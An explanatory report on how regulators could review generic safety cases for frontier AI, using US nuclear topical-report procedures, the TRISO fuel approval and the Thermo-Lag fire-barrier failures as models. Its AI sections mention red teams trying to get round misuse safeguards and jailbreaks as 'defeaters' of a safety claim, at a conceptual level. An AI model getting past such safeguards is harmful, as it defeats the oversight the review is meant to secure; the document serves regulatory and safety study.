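# How regulators can review generic safety cases written by AI developers

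## What a generic safety case is and what it means to review one

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The company that builds or runs the system writes it, and a regulator, an auditor or sometimes the company's own board reads it before deciding whether the system may go ahead. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the method entered formal use in the British nuclear industry in 1965. It has since spread to railways, aviation, petrochemical plants, military equipment and self-driving cars. Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, have also taken an interest in it since 2024.

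A generic safety case covers a method, a safeguard, a design or a class of systems, while an ordinary one covers a single plant or model. Generic cases save work because the regulator reviews the document once and later applicants rely on the result. But if the review misses a mistake, the mistake affects every application that relies on it. The companies that write these documents are also usually the ones the regulator oversees.

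### The parts of a safety case

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation tells its inspectors to look for a trail from claims through arguments to evidence (*The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases*, 2022). A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "the fuel keeps its integrity as a barrier to radioactive release in normal operation and foreseeable faults". Evidence is the facts offered to support the claim, such as test results, calculations and operating records. The argument explains why those facts give enough reason to believe the claim. Assumptions are whatever the writer takes as given, and inspectors expect to see the basis for each important one and how much the result depends on it.

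Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, add that a safety case needs an objective, which defines "safe enough", and a scope, which states where the argument holds. Their illustrative objective limits the chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people to one in ten million per year. They also treat the system as unsafe until the argument shows otherwise, so good test results or a completed checklist are not a safety case on their own.

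*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary developer whose AI assistant, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. A novice is defined as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer's top claim is that, with safeguards, the assistant does not raise the risk above a threshold T, which could be a number of expected deaths per year.

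To support the claim, the developer pays a red team to try to get round the safeguards and extract answers to a set of harmful requests. For each member, it plots the number of requests answered against the hours spent. These curves go into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. The model also needs a novice's chance of success for each amount of time invested, and the share of novices willing to invest that much. It multiplies the two at each length of time and adds up the products to get the chance that an average attempt succeeds. Safeguards make each step take longer, so more novices give up before they succeed. The developer estimates the risk with the safeguarded assistant available, subtracts the risk that would exist without it, and compares the difference with T.

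| Part | In the misuse example | Where a reviewer might push |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Added risk stays below T | Who chose T, and why that number? |
| Argument | The forecast for the next month is below T, and the developer can fix or restrict the assistant within a month | Has it ever fixed anything that fast? |
| Evidence | Red-team curves and the uplift estimate | Are all the red team's results there? |
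| Assumption | Red-teamers are more skilled than novices; the model behaves in tests as it does in use | What would show that either is false? |
| Scope | Novices using one pathway to harm | What about experts, or another pathway? |

Clymer and colleagues say that the month in the argument is an arbitrary stand-in. The scope matters just as much, because a reader could accept every number and still reject the top claim on the grounds that skilled attackers, whom the red-team exercise was not designed to represent, gain more from the assistant than novices do. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) uses the term "defeater" for a fact that would undo a claim, and its worked case lists defeaters alongside the claims. A black-market jailbreak (a trick for getting past the safeguards) that the red team had never tried would be a defeater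 in this argument.

### Generic and specific cases

Rail regulation has the clearest vocabulary for generic safety cases. CENELEC's *EN 50129* (2026), the European standard for safety-related signalling electronics, applies both to generic systems and to systems for specific applications. The Irish rail regulator, CRR, requires a project to submit a safety case for its own application. That document can refer to a generic case for a product or a type of application, but the generic case never replaces it. American nuclear practice is similar. A plant owner may cite a generic document, called a topical report, only after showing that its use is "within the conditions in the topical report defining its application", as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *General Information on Topical Reports* puts it.

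Suppose the developer in the misuse example wrote a generic case for its safeguards: identity checks, account bans, classifiers that screen requests and answers, and fast patching of known jailbreaks. A regulator then accepted the case for assistants that users reach through the developer's own servers. For the next model, the developer has to show in the specific case that the same safeguards are running at the same settings, that the model's abilities without safeguards are no greater than the generic case allowed for, and that the red-team results still hold, even though the red team may never have tested this model. If the developer instead published the model's weights for anyone to download, the approval would not cover that release, because users could run the model without the identity checks or the classifiers.

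Some parts of a safety case are easier to reuse across models than others. Clymer and colleagues propose testing account bans separately, with a different red team that tries to evade the identity checks, and they note that a developer needs to run this test only once for a given set of checks. Bans therefore suit a generic case well. Refusal training is a poor subject for one because it is part of a particular model, and a jailbreak that fails on one model may work on its successor.

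Generic safety cases face a serious objection. Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, criticise proposals to split AI safety cases into pieces, such as a case for pre-training alone, because the steps of development affect one another and a safety case is valuable for covering the whole system. The Office for Nuclear Regulation has seen this problem in practice, where companies assemble large cases from separately approved documents and then presume the whole is sound once every document is signed. This is a strong reason not to treat a generic approval as a pass. The objection is weaker if the specific case must make a new argument at every point where the approved piece meets the rest of the system, though that extra work reduces the saving that made the generic case attractive.

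### Why developers write the analysis, and what goes wrong

Buhl and colleagues grant that detailed rules are easier than safety cases to enforce consistently and easier for outsiders to scrutinise. But to write such rules, a regulator needs to know already which precautions work, and for frontier AI even the experts have little confidence about that. Developers have the data first, and they have most of the expertise, some of which is tacit and hard to convey even under a duty to share information.

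In British nuclear regulation, the operator is legally responsible for the safety case and its adequacy. The International Atomic Energy Agency also requires the operating organisation to carry out and document the safety assessment, which must then be independently verified. A regulator that wrote the analysis itself would blur that responsibility and have to review its own work. The Office for Nuclear Regulation also regards the safety case primarily as a tool for the operator to manage its own plant.

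The party that writes the safety case has the most to gain from a favourable answer. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan with 14 servicemen aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry, concluded that safety cases were commonly written to show that a system was safe, when they should have examined what might make it unsafe, and that they tended to give the answer the customer or designer wanted. He also found that auditors seldom looked beyond the process to the substance. Operators at the aircraft's base did not know that the original Nimrod safety case existed, and only one computer terminal, at the contractor's site, gave full access to it. The Office for Nuclear Regulation reprints these findings for its inspectors because they match some of its own experience.

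Selective evidence is harder to catch than a fixed conclusion, since each item in the file may be accurate. The same guide describes a "good news culture" in which authors play down difficulties or defer them to a future action plan, and in which expert judgement usually supports the claim. A crude test for reviewers is whether expert judgement ever goes against the developer. If it never does, something is probably missing.

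Feakins and colleagues see a related weakness in AI safety cases, which developers mostly write at the end of development and base on a failure to find problems. They point out that aircraft makers justify calling a plane safe by citing design decisions made throughout development, rather than the fact that it stayed up during tests. The misuse example partly addresses this weakness because its red team keeps attacking after release, but it still starts from a finished model.

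The hardest problem is that the reviewer depends on the developer for facts. In the misuse example, the developer chooses the red team, the requests and the stopping point. A regulator who receives only the final curve cannot tell whether it includes the best attacker's results. Full access to the model would help, but the regulator could still be relying on the developer's criteria. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the AI Office, which enforces the European Union's rules for general-purpose models, still works partly with the companies' own criteria. The companies decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. British MPs received similar evidence that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for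 themselves whether their systems meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

The gap can also widen over time. Buhl and colleagues warn that regulators who no longer have to specify good practice may rely on industry for information and build up less expertise. Hiring people who can challenge the developers costs money, and government budgets vary widely. The American federal testing centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

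One proposed remedy is a "risk case", in which a third party argues that the system is dangerous and the regulator reads it alongside the safety case. Buhl and colleagues think this could reduce confirmation bias. Feakins and colleagues reply that Britain's Ministry of Defence looked at risk cases and rejected them. Neither side has much data. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that even ordinary safety cases are effective, although most practitioners believe they are.

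### The five acts of a review

Whatever names a regulator uses, reviewing a safety case comes down to five acts.

Reviewing a safety case begins with an acceptance review, which decides only whether the submission is complete enough to assess. The reviewer checks that it includes the top claim, the scope, the assumptions and the cited evidence. British nuclear inspectors are similarly advised that it may not be appropriate to assess a submission yet if it offers arguments and evidence but no clear top-level claims. The reviewer should return a misuse safety case to its author if it leaves T undefined or reports red-team results without the hours worked.

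The reviewer then sends requests for additional information, which are formal written questions that the submitter must answer before the review can close. Putting them in writing matters because the answers become part of the record on which later users rely. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, includes both questions and answers in the approved version of a topical report. The most useful questions are about things the developer had no reason to volunteer, such as abandoned tests or an earlier, stricter threshold.

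Independent checking is the only part of a review that does not rely on the developer's word. In sampling, the regulator examines chosen parts of the case in depth. In confirmatory analysis, the regulator or its contractor runs a test or calculation to check the developer's result. Buhl and colleagues suggest that reviewers reproduce selected evaluations of a model's capabilities. The regulator should sample the parts that matter most to the argument. In the misuse example, it would learn more from a few weeks of attacks by its own red team than from a line-by-line reading of the uplift model, since every later number depends on how hard the safeguards are to evade. A former railway inspector, whose evidence Haddon-Cave cited, complained of audits that "tended to chase paper trails" without finding out what was happening in practice.

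The regulator then writes a safety evaluation, its own account of what it accepts, why, and under what conditions and limitations. These matter most for a generic case because they determine when a later applicant may rely on the approved document. A vague condition, such as "for similar models", leaves that decision to the developer. A usable condition is one that a third party can check by measurement. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case that allows for one year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software, after which the developer must write a new case.

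Last, the regulator must be able to reopen a safety case when facts change. British nuclear licensees must review their safety cases periodically, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation also expects updates after modifications and incidents. For AI, Buhl and colleagues give a new jailbreak or a significant enhancement after release as reasons to reopen a case. Reopening a generic case has wider effects than reopening a specific one, because every application that cited it loses part of its support at once. A regulator therefore needs a list of which developers have relied on which generic cases, and some idea beforehand of what those developers must do while a case is under review.

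### Where AI stands

Frontier developers now write safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies for assessing and limiting risk, and reports on individual models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) still treats full safety cases as an aspiration. In Britain the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, examines models before release under voluntary agreements, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported in October. *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, stresses that the institute is not a regulator and lists the lack of independent verification of safety claims among ten gaps in the country's framework. The European AI Office has had the power since August to demand documents and run its own evaluations.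 The White House has asked developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release, under a framework that it does not plan to publish, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. By the end of November 2026 no generic AI safety case was publicly known to have a regulator's formal approval, although a decision made under an unpublished framework might not have been disclosed.

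## The US nuclear regulator's topical reports

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear power plants, routinely approves generic safety documents from industry, known as topical reports. A topical report might cover a component's design, a calculation method or a test programme, so its scope is usually much narrower than a whole plant. NRC staff follow an internal office instruction, LIC-500, which dates from 2002. The current version appears to be Revision 9, the NRC's *Topical Report Process* (2022), which took effect in January 2022.

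### Who may submit a report, and who pays

Plant owners, vendors and industry organisations may submit topical reports, either on their own initiative or because NRC staff have asked for one. LIC-500 calls the submitter the sponsor. A report should meet three criteria:

- It deals with a specific safety-related or other generic subject that needs a safety evaluation, and the staff can evaluate that subject independently of any one licence application.
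- It applies to several licensees, to several licensing requests, or to both.
- It makes the review of later applications more efficient.

Feakins and colleagues object to splitting up AI safety cases. The requirement for independent evaluation partly addresses their objection, because it would probably rule out safeguards such as refusal training.

The staff can make exceptions in the public interest, especially to the requirement that a report have several users. The NRC's *Governing Regulations and Requirements for Topical Reports* requires the sponsor to justify an exception in writing. It might argue that the report would help resolve a safety issue or save the industry a lot of money. The staff must then decide whether the review is worth the time it would take from other work, such as licensing.

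Sponsors normally pay the full cost of the review. The agency's chief financial officer can grant an exemption, but the cost then passes to other licensees, according to the NRC's *Topical Report Submittal Procedure*. Under the NRC's *Topical Report Process* (2009), an earlier version of LIC-500, a report could qualify for an exemption if it helped the agency improve its own generic regulation or if senior NRC managers had asked for it. An AI regulator would also have to decide whether to exempt sponsors, since a generic case for a safeguard may help competitors who paid nothing towards its review.

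Sponsors may ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to withhold proprietary information from the public. They mark the sensitive passages and explain why each is proprietary, and the NRC staff decide whether to agree. If a sponsor marks a whole page when only a few numbers are sensitive, the staff have grounds to reject the request. The rules do not require sponsors to produce a public version, with blanks in place of the sensitive material, but the NRC strongly encourages it.

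Any information the staff rely on for a finding must go on the docket, the official record of the review, even if the public cannot see all of it. An answer given in a meeting or a calculation the staff saw during a visit is therefore not enough by itself. The sponsor must also supply public and proprietary versions of the staff's questions and its own replies.

### The seven phases

**Submission** includes contacts before the report is delivered. Most sponsors ask for a pre-submittal meeting, which the NRC recommends holding three to six months before they submit the report. They should send a summary and any slides at least 15 working days before the meeting, or 30 days before if they want it closed to the public. At the meeting, they should point out any departures from current practice and any difficulties they expect in the review. The staff comment on the scope and level of detail but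 reserve judgement on whether the report is acceptable.

In **work plan development**, a project manager and the heads of the technical branches estimate the hours needed and assign reviewers. They also decide whether to hire a contractor and whether to plan an audit, in which staff examine the sponsor's calculations and records directly.

The regulator calls its **completeness review** an acceptance review. For a complex report, the technical reviewers should give their view within 60 days of the submittal letter. They can accept the report, reject it, or give the sponsor a chance to supplement it. LIC-500 rules out conceptual or incomplete preliminary material. If the report is accepted, the sponsor receives a schedule and an estimate of the staff effort. The project manager must tell the sponsor about any later change of 25 per cent or more.

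The detailed technical review starts with the staff reading the report until they understand it. They then begin drafting their safety evaluation, leaving "holes" where they still need information, and send the sponsor requests for additional information. A separate instruction, LIC-115, governs these requests.

During the **draft safety evaluation** phase, the staff fill the gaps and set the conditions and limitations. A limitation is a bound on where the report applies, such as a range of pressures. A condition is something a later applicant must supply or do, such as providing data from its own plant. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that advises the NRC, may also review the report and the draft. If the agency's lawyers have not reviewed the evaluation by the time the NRC issues it, the project manager marks it "NOT REVIEWED" and the lawyers examine it when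 an application first cites it.

The staff show the sponsor the draft before it becomes final, but they should ask only whether they have marked proprietary information correctly. In 2009 sponsors also had ten working days to point out factual errors and unclear passages. The narrower request leaves less room to bargain over the conditions, but it also removes a formal chance to catch mistakes. To compensate, LIC-500 has the staff explain their concerns, and their reasons for any conditions, earlier in the review.

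The staff then issue the **final safety evaluation**, taking account of the proprietary markings and any comments from the advisory committee.

The last phase produces the "-A" version, whose suffix marks the report as accepted for use. The sponsor prepares it and must include the NRC's approval letter, the safety evaluation, and the questions and answers. If the sponsor has worked its answers into the main text, it can replace the questions and answers with a table showing where each change went. LIC-500 allows three to six months for this, although the NRC's public summary gives 60 days or another agreed period. The staff check that nothing technical has changed since the evaluation, then issue a verification letter. Applicants may normally cite the report only after the staff have issued that letter.

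### Writing the evaluation before asking the questions

Under LIC-500, the staff draft their conclusions before they have all the evidence. Where they cannot support a finding, they leave a gap in the draft and issue a request for additional information to fill it. The draft stays internal, and the staff use it to track which issues the sponsor has resolved.

Suppose a reviewer of the misuse case begins a sentence with "The red-team results give a conservative estimate of how long a novice would need, because..." To finish it, the reviewer needs to know how the red team's skill compares with a novice's, how many hours each member worked and whether the developer left out any results. If the file doesn't include the hours, the reviewer asks for them. Information about the developer's office security would not help complete the sentence, even if it were interesting.

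Drafting first ties each question to a decision and lets the staff see when they have asked enough. But a reviewer who has half-written an approval may look for facts that complete it and overlook reasons to refuse. Haddon-Cave found a similar problem among people who write safety cases. A regulator could reduce this risk by having someone outside the drafting team look for defeaters, but LIC-500 does not require this for every report.

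When a sponsor's answer is unsatisfactory, the staff can hold a meeting, carry out an audit or ask more questions. If the sponsor still cannot resolve the issue, the staff can suspend or close the review, or impose a condition or limitation. A condition leaves a later applicant to supply the missing evidence. That is sensible if the applicant will have data that the sponsor lacks, such as data about a particular reactor. If nobody knows how to get the data, the condition only delays the refusal.

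### Review times and workload

A sponsor can propose one of four review pathways, but the NRC decides which to use. LIC-500 sets these planned times:

| Pathway | Use | Checks and questions | Planned time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Complex new or revised reports | Full acceptance review; questions as needed | Two years |
| Compressed | Simpler new or revised reports | Acceptance review; only minor questions expected | One year |
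| Uncomplicated | Minor revisions with no open issues expected | No separate acceptance review; no questions expected | Six months, up to 12 |
| Safety evaluation confirmation | Reports whose subject an existing evaluation already covers | No separate acceptance review; no questions expected | Three months, up to six |

Two years is a long time for an AI safeguard, since a developer may release several models in that period. The shorter pathways are more promising, but they are quick because staff already understand the subject or can build on an earlier evaluation. Staff reviewing a first generic safety case for AI would have neither advantage.

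Time spent in the queue matters as well as review time. In *NRC Revision Initiative to the Topical Report Process (LIC-500)*, Drake (2016) reported about 70 topical reports in process. Drake, an NRC project manager, explained that these reports had historically had low priority and the agency had lost staff to its work on the Fukushima accident and to a licensing backlog. Monthly meetings with vendors' managers had sped up some reports that the vendors considered urgent. This account is ten years old, and the NRC has since dropped its priority scheme and added the different timelines, but it still shows how generic reviews can fall behind when the same specialists also have applications with firmer deadlines.

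The NRC's process for topical reports may change further. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, directed the NRC to revise its regulations and guidance wholesale and issue final versions within 18 months, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. In March 2026 officials said they were on target to meet the 23 November deadline, Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reported. The reorganisation that the agency announced in February, described in Nuclear News' *NRC reorganization aims to speed up licensing* (2026), could also move the branch that manages topical reports. The NRC's submittal page, last updated in August 2025, still directed sponsors to LIC-500. Revision 9 of LIC-500 has a certification date of January 2027.

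### The TRISO report

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry, took a report on TRISO (tristructural isotropic) nuclear fuel through this process in 2019 and 2020. The fuel consists of tiny particles, each with a kernel of uranium, carbon and oxygen inside a soft carbon buffer. Two denser carbon layers, with a layer of silicon carbide between them, surround the buffer. The coatings hold back radioactive fission products, so reactor designers want to count the particles themselves as a main barrier to a release.

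Many reactor designs use these particles, which made them a good subject for a generic review. EPRI's *Uranium Oxycarbide (UCO) Tristructural Isotropic (TRISO) Coated Particle Fuel Performance* (2019) relied on two irradiation tests from a Department of Energy programme, AGR-1 and AGR-2. The company BWXT prepared the report under contract, with technical content from Idaho National Laboratory and help from Framatome, Kairos Power, StarCore Nuclear and X-energy. Several of these companies stood to gain from approval, but the central data came from the government. A regulator reviewing a developer's own red-team results would not have that reassurance.

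EPRI asked the NRC to approve three conclusions:

- The two tests demonstrated the particles' performance over a range of normal and accident conditions, and provided a foundation for using them in high-temperature reactors.
- Particles whose layers fell within the measured range of properties could be relied on to perform satisfactorily.
- Reactor developers could use the combined data on particle failures and fission-product releases in licensing.

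EPRI (2019) had told the staff at the pre-submittal meeting that it wanted them to approve the conclusions and focus their review on the test programme. It offered the history of earlier TRISO fuel only as background, so the staff stated which chapters they had not reviewed for approval. Without such a statement, a later applicant could cite a background chapter as though the NRC had endorsed it.

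| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 8 May 2019 | EPRI and the NRC hold a pre-submittal meeting |
| 31 May 2019 | EPRI submits the report |
| 5 August 2019 | The NRC accepts it for review |
| 8–9 October 2019 | Staff carry out an audit at Idaho National Laboratory |
| 19 November 2019 | Staff send draft questions |
| 2 January 2020 | Staff issue formal questions |
| 26 February and 9 March 2020 | EPRI answers |
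| 29 April 2020 | Staff send a draft evaluation to the advisory committee |
| 4 August 2020 | The committee recommends issuing the evaluation |
| 11 August 2020 | The NRC issues its final safety evaluation |
| 23 November 2020 | EPRI sends the "-A" version |

The NRC had expected to issue its evaluation by May 2020 but finished about three months late. The process took just under 18 months from submission to delivery of the approved version.

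### What the test results could support

In the AGR-1 irradiation, none of about 300,000 particles failed, but the failure rate could still be above zero. If each particle fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures among *n* particles is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives an upper bound on *p* of roughly 3/*n* at 95 per cent confidence. For 300,000 particles, the bound is about one in 100,000, close to EPRI's figure of 1.1 × 10<sup>−5</sup>.

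AGR-2 had up to four failures among 114,000 particles. At the same confidence, four observed failures are compatible with about nine expected failures. Dividing nine by 114,000 gives about 8 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, consistent with EPRI's conservative bound of 8.1 × 10<sup>−5</sup>.

These bounds apply to a population of particles under the test conditions, and the NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation* limits their use beyond those conditions. The laboratory also heated irradiated fuel to between 1,600°C and 1,800°C to simulate accidents. At 95 per cent confidence, the upper bound on failures of the silicon carbide layer rose from 3.6 × 10<sup>−5</sup> during irradiation to 1.7 × 10<sup>−4</sup> at 1,600°C and 1.3 × 10<sup>−3</sup> at 1,800°C. The staff accepted the high-temperature data as valid but did not let applicants apply them directly to a reactor accident. Above roughly 1,600°C, an applicant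 must show that the tests cover its accident scenario or provide further analysis or testing. Sudden increases in power also need separate justification.

### The staff's questions

The staff sent EPRI five questions, and in one they requested a table with a clear range for each particle property EPRI wanted approved. EPRI revised its table of measured properties and added an appendix with the manufacturing specifications. The specifications allowed a wider range than the test particles had shown, sometimes much wider, and the staff based their approval on the measured values. A reviewer of AI safeguards could make the same distinction between the settings a developer's policy permits and the settings its red team tested.

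Another question led to more discussion of carbon content. The right amount depends on burnup (the share of the original uranium atoms that have undergone fission), so the staff agreed that no single limit would suit every particle. They accepted a range and required later applicants to justify any meaningful departure from it.

The fifth question concerned quality assurance. The report had not explained which controls governed the laboratory's work, and it carried a notice that its technical contents had not been prepared under EPRI's own nuclear quality programme. EPRI (2020) replied that the laboratory had followed a quality programme the NRC had assessed in 2012. The NRC staff accepted this reply, which consisted of two short paragraphs and three flow charts. They had also audited the underlying data and test results in Idaho, so they had more evidence than the reply alone.

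The NRC staff mention no confirmatory test or calculation of their own in the evaluation. They relied on the audit, comparisons with earlier fuel and EPRI's answers. Relying on this evidence was easier to defend than it would be for most AI developers, because the data came from a long government programme and the staff could inspect the records at their source.

### Conditions for later applicants

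The staff approved all three conclusions, with two limitations and three conditions:

| Gap in the evidence | What a later applicant must do |
|---|---|
| The conclusions cover particles, but a reactor uses them inside pebbles or blocks | Qualify the complete fuel form and account for the effects of the reactor design |
| The acceptable carbon content depends on burnup | Stay within the ranges in the report or justify any meaningful difference |
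| Designs use different kernel sizes, which the table of layer properties does not cover | Compare its particles with the tested ones, including the stresses on their coatings |
| The highest values of different operating conditions did not all occur in the same test | Stay within the tested bounds or justify the proposed conditions, allowing for uncertainty |
| Non-gaseous, short-lived fission products had decayed before the laboratory examined the fuel | Assess their effect on the safety analysis and radiation doses |

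Gaps are easy to miss when the maximum values come from separate tests. If one test reaches the highest temperature and another the highest burnup, a reactor that reached both at once would stay within each limit but go beyond anything the laboratory had tested. An AI developer could create a similar gap by testing its most capable model only with stronger safeguards and its weakest safeguards only on a less capable model.

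The staff could find the gap in the fission product data only by asking what the measurements could not have detected. The laboratory found no short-lived, non-gaseous products because they had already decayed, so their absence from the data was not evidence that the particles had retained them.

In *Safety Evaluation, Revision 2 for Topical Report* (2020), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards agreed with the conditions but called the report only "a starting point for a fuel design". Manufacturing the complete fuel could crack the particles' coatings or introduce other problems the tests had not covered, so developers would probably need more irradiation tests. The committee also asked about the temperature readings, since the instruments could drift. Members Rempe and Petti did not take part in its deliberations. The letter gives no reason, but EPRI's report lists a D. Petti among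 its contributors from Idaho. In a specialised field, a regulator may struggle to find experts who did not help to produce the evidence.

### How developers used the approval

The University of Illinois later relied on the TRISO report in its own topical report, for a micro-reactor design from Ultra Safe Nuclear Corporation. According to the NRC, the university used the approved data to help qualify the particles, but the design places them in a new kind of ceramic pellet. The NRC's approval of the TRISO report does not cover that pellet, so the applicant must supply evidence for it. Because one generic report depends on the other, a mistake in the TRISO report could also affect any reactor application that cites the Illinois report.

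Kairos Power, which had helped EPRI prepare the report, also proposed TRISO fuel for its reactor, according to *US-NRC*, a joint report by the NRC and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission. The two regulators completed another report, *Tristructural Isotropic (TRISO) Fuel Qualification*, in June 2023, but it did not set out an official position for either agency.

The staff check that every application meets the conditions. For TRISO fuel, meeting them satisfies only part of the requirement to keep a reactor's fuel within safe limits. An applicant that goes outside an approved report's limits must provide a full independent analysis.

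If an applicant cites a report that the NRC has not yet approved, the staff can review the relevant parts within that application, wait for the generic review to finish, or reject the application if the extra work would delay it too much. Accepting the material in one application does not give the report generic approval. This rule would matter for AI too, because a developer might otherwise treat permission to release one model as approval of its safeguards for every later model.

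### Revising or withdrawing a report

To change an approved report, the sponsor submits a revision through the same process. The revision keeps the original identifier and adds a revision number, but it has no "-A" suffix until the NRC accepts it. Its cover must state that it replaces all earlier versions.

A sponsor can also withdraw an obsolete report by writing to the NRC. Once the staff class the report as withdrawn, no licence application can cite it, but the sponsor may submit a replacement under a new identifier. The NRC's submittal procedure describes withdrawal at the sponsor's request and does not cover what happens to plants that already rely on the report, though the agency has other powers to deal with unsafe plants. A regulator of generic AI safety cases could not leave withdrawal to the sponsor, which might have little reason to give up its own approval after someone finds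 a new jailbreak.

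## Two nuclear reviews that turned on testing

For the TRISO fuel report, the NRC could rely on government data that its staff had audited. It had much weaker evidence for Thermo-Lag, a fire barrier it accepted in the early 1980s after reading a handful of test reports. When plant owners later wrote generic guidance on debris that could block a reactor's cooling pumps, the NRC helped pay for experiments alongside its review. The experiments revealed chemical effects that plant owners could not calculate using the guidance.

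### What the Thermo-Lag reports claimed

In March 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant damaged several safety systems. Five years later the NRC published rules for protecting the cables a plant needs to shut down safely. The rules allowed plants to wrap these cables in a fire barrier, among other methods. The barrier had to last one hour in areas with fire detectors and automatic sprinklers, and three hours elsewhere. Thermal Science, a St Louis company, sold a barrier called Thermo-Lag with both ratings, and it became the most common one in American nuclear plants. The amount used varied widely. Monticello protected two conduits (pipes that carry cables) with it, while one unit at Comanche Peak in Texas had more than 20,000 square feet.

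The ratings came from a standard furnace test, ASTM E119. A laboratory wraps a length of cable tray or conduit in the barrier, heats it along a fixed temperature curve and records the temperature inside. Under the NRC's criterion, the barrier fails once the inside has warmed by more than 250°F, so a test that starts at 75°F has a limit of 325°F. Thickness, fastener spacing and how installers seal the joints can all change the result, so a plant had to copy the tested construction or justify any departure from it.

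Miraglia, Plisco and West (1992), in *Final Report of the Special Review Team for the Review of Thermo-Lag*, identified 49 fire tests of the material between 1981 and 1990. NRC staff had reviewed four of the reports when licensing plants:

| Plant | Test | Staff decision |
|---|---|---|
| Comanche Peak | One hour, by Southwest Research Institute | Accepted, December 1981 |
| Susquehanna | "Simulated" one-hour test by Thermal Science | Rejected, July 1982 |
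| Susquehanna | One hour, by Southwest Research Institute | Accepted for conduits but not cable trays, November 1982 |
| Washington Nuclear Project 2 | Three hours, at Thermal Science's own site | Accepted, May 1983 |

The rejection at Susquehanna shows that the staff could read a test report critically. They objected to the furnace control, the temperature sensors, the quality assurance and the vague account of how the specimen was assembled. But all three tests they accepted used material sprayed directly onto the specimen. Most plants instead fastened prefabricated panels together, which left joints that a sprayed coating does not have. Most of the 49 tests covered panels, but the staff do not appear to have reviewed those reports.

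### Who wrote the reports

Twenty-eight of the 49 tests took place at Thermal Science's site and involved Industrial Testing Laboratories, a firm whose name appeared on the reports. At a meeting in October 1991, an NRC engineer asked whether the firm's involvement really made the tests independent. Rubin Feldman, the president of Thermal Science, replied that it was "as independent as you can make it". The NRC's executive director, Travers (1999), quotes the exchange in *EA-95-009*.

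Two months later, NRC inspectors visited Thermal Science and found that the company had built the specimens, run the tests and written the reports itself. A laboratory representative told them that his role in the tests ended when he had the raw temperature charts. He had given the finished reports only a minimal review and had not checked their figures against the charts.

A reviewer could not have learned this just by reading the reports, because they looked like an outside laboratory's work. An AI regulator could be misled in the same way if a developer drafted a red-team report for an outside evaluator to sign. The regulator would need to get the attack logs directly from the evaluator and ask who wrote each part of the report.

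Other faults were visible on paper. Miraglia and his colleagues reviewed 34 of the reports, with help from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and found problems such as these:

- A test of a fire wall used a specimen three feet square. The standard calls for at least 100 square feet.
- Thermal Science said the material took 30 days to cure, but one specimen went into the furnace after 16.
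- The cable trays in the reports from Industrial Testing Laboratories were 6 or 12 inches wide. Plants had trays up to 36 inches wide.
- One test was supposed to show that either wire ties or steel bands would hold the panels. It alternated the two, so it could not show that either worked alone.

A thorough document review in 1982 could therefore have cast doubt on some of the ratings, but it could not have established how long the barriers would last.

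The barrier also traps heat in normal use, so engineers reduce the current that the cables may carry. Thermal Science reported reductions of 7 to 28 per cent for cable trays with a one-hour barrier, while a test at Southwest Research Institute found 37 per cent. In 1991 the company sent results from Underwriters Laboratories to the NRC and called them the most conservative available to it. Travers concluded that the company knew of a newer and more conservative result from the same laboratory. Thermal Science denied deliberately withholding anything.

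### What the fire tests found

Gulf States Utilities, which ran the River Bend plant in Louisiana, noticed discrepancies between Thermal Science's installation manual, the plant's own manual and the original fire tests. In October 1989 it had Southwest Research Institute test a 30-inch-wide aluminium cable tray inside a barrier rated for three hours. Temperatures at the sensors in the tray passed the failure limit after about 45 to 80 minutes, and a power cable failed at 60 minutes, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 91-47* (1991). The tray collapsed in less than 90 minutes.

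Thermal Science blamed the way the specimen had been built. The tray shared a support with another tray wrapped in a different company's product, and Thermal Science believed the seam between the two materials had opened and let hot gas in. Miraglia and colleagues checked this against the temperature records, which a report giving only a pass or fail would not have included. A sensor closer to the seam showed no sign of hot gas when the one farther along overheated. A narrow jet could have missed the first sensor and hit the second, but they thought it more plausible that the Thermo-Lag around the tray had failed by itself.

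The NRC had received warnings before this. In 1987 its inspectors at the Washington plant found that workers had applied some barriers improperly and in untested arrangements. Preliminary tests suggested that the one-hour barriers might last 32 to 50 minutes and the three-hour barriers 150 to 160 minutes. The plant replaced some of the barriers and qualified others through more tests at Thermal Science's site.

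In December 1989 Gulf States wrote to the NRC about the failed River Bend test. The agency did not alert other plants until August 1991, after it had received allegations about the material and set up the special review team. In April 1992 the team called Thermo-Lag's fire ratings "indeterminate", meaning that the evidence did not establish them. It still considered the safety significance relatively low, because the barriers gave some protection and most of the protected areas contained little that could burn and had other fire defences.

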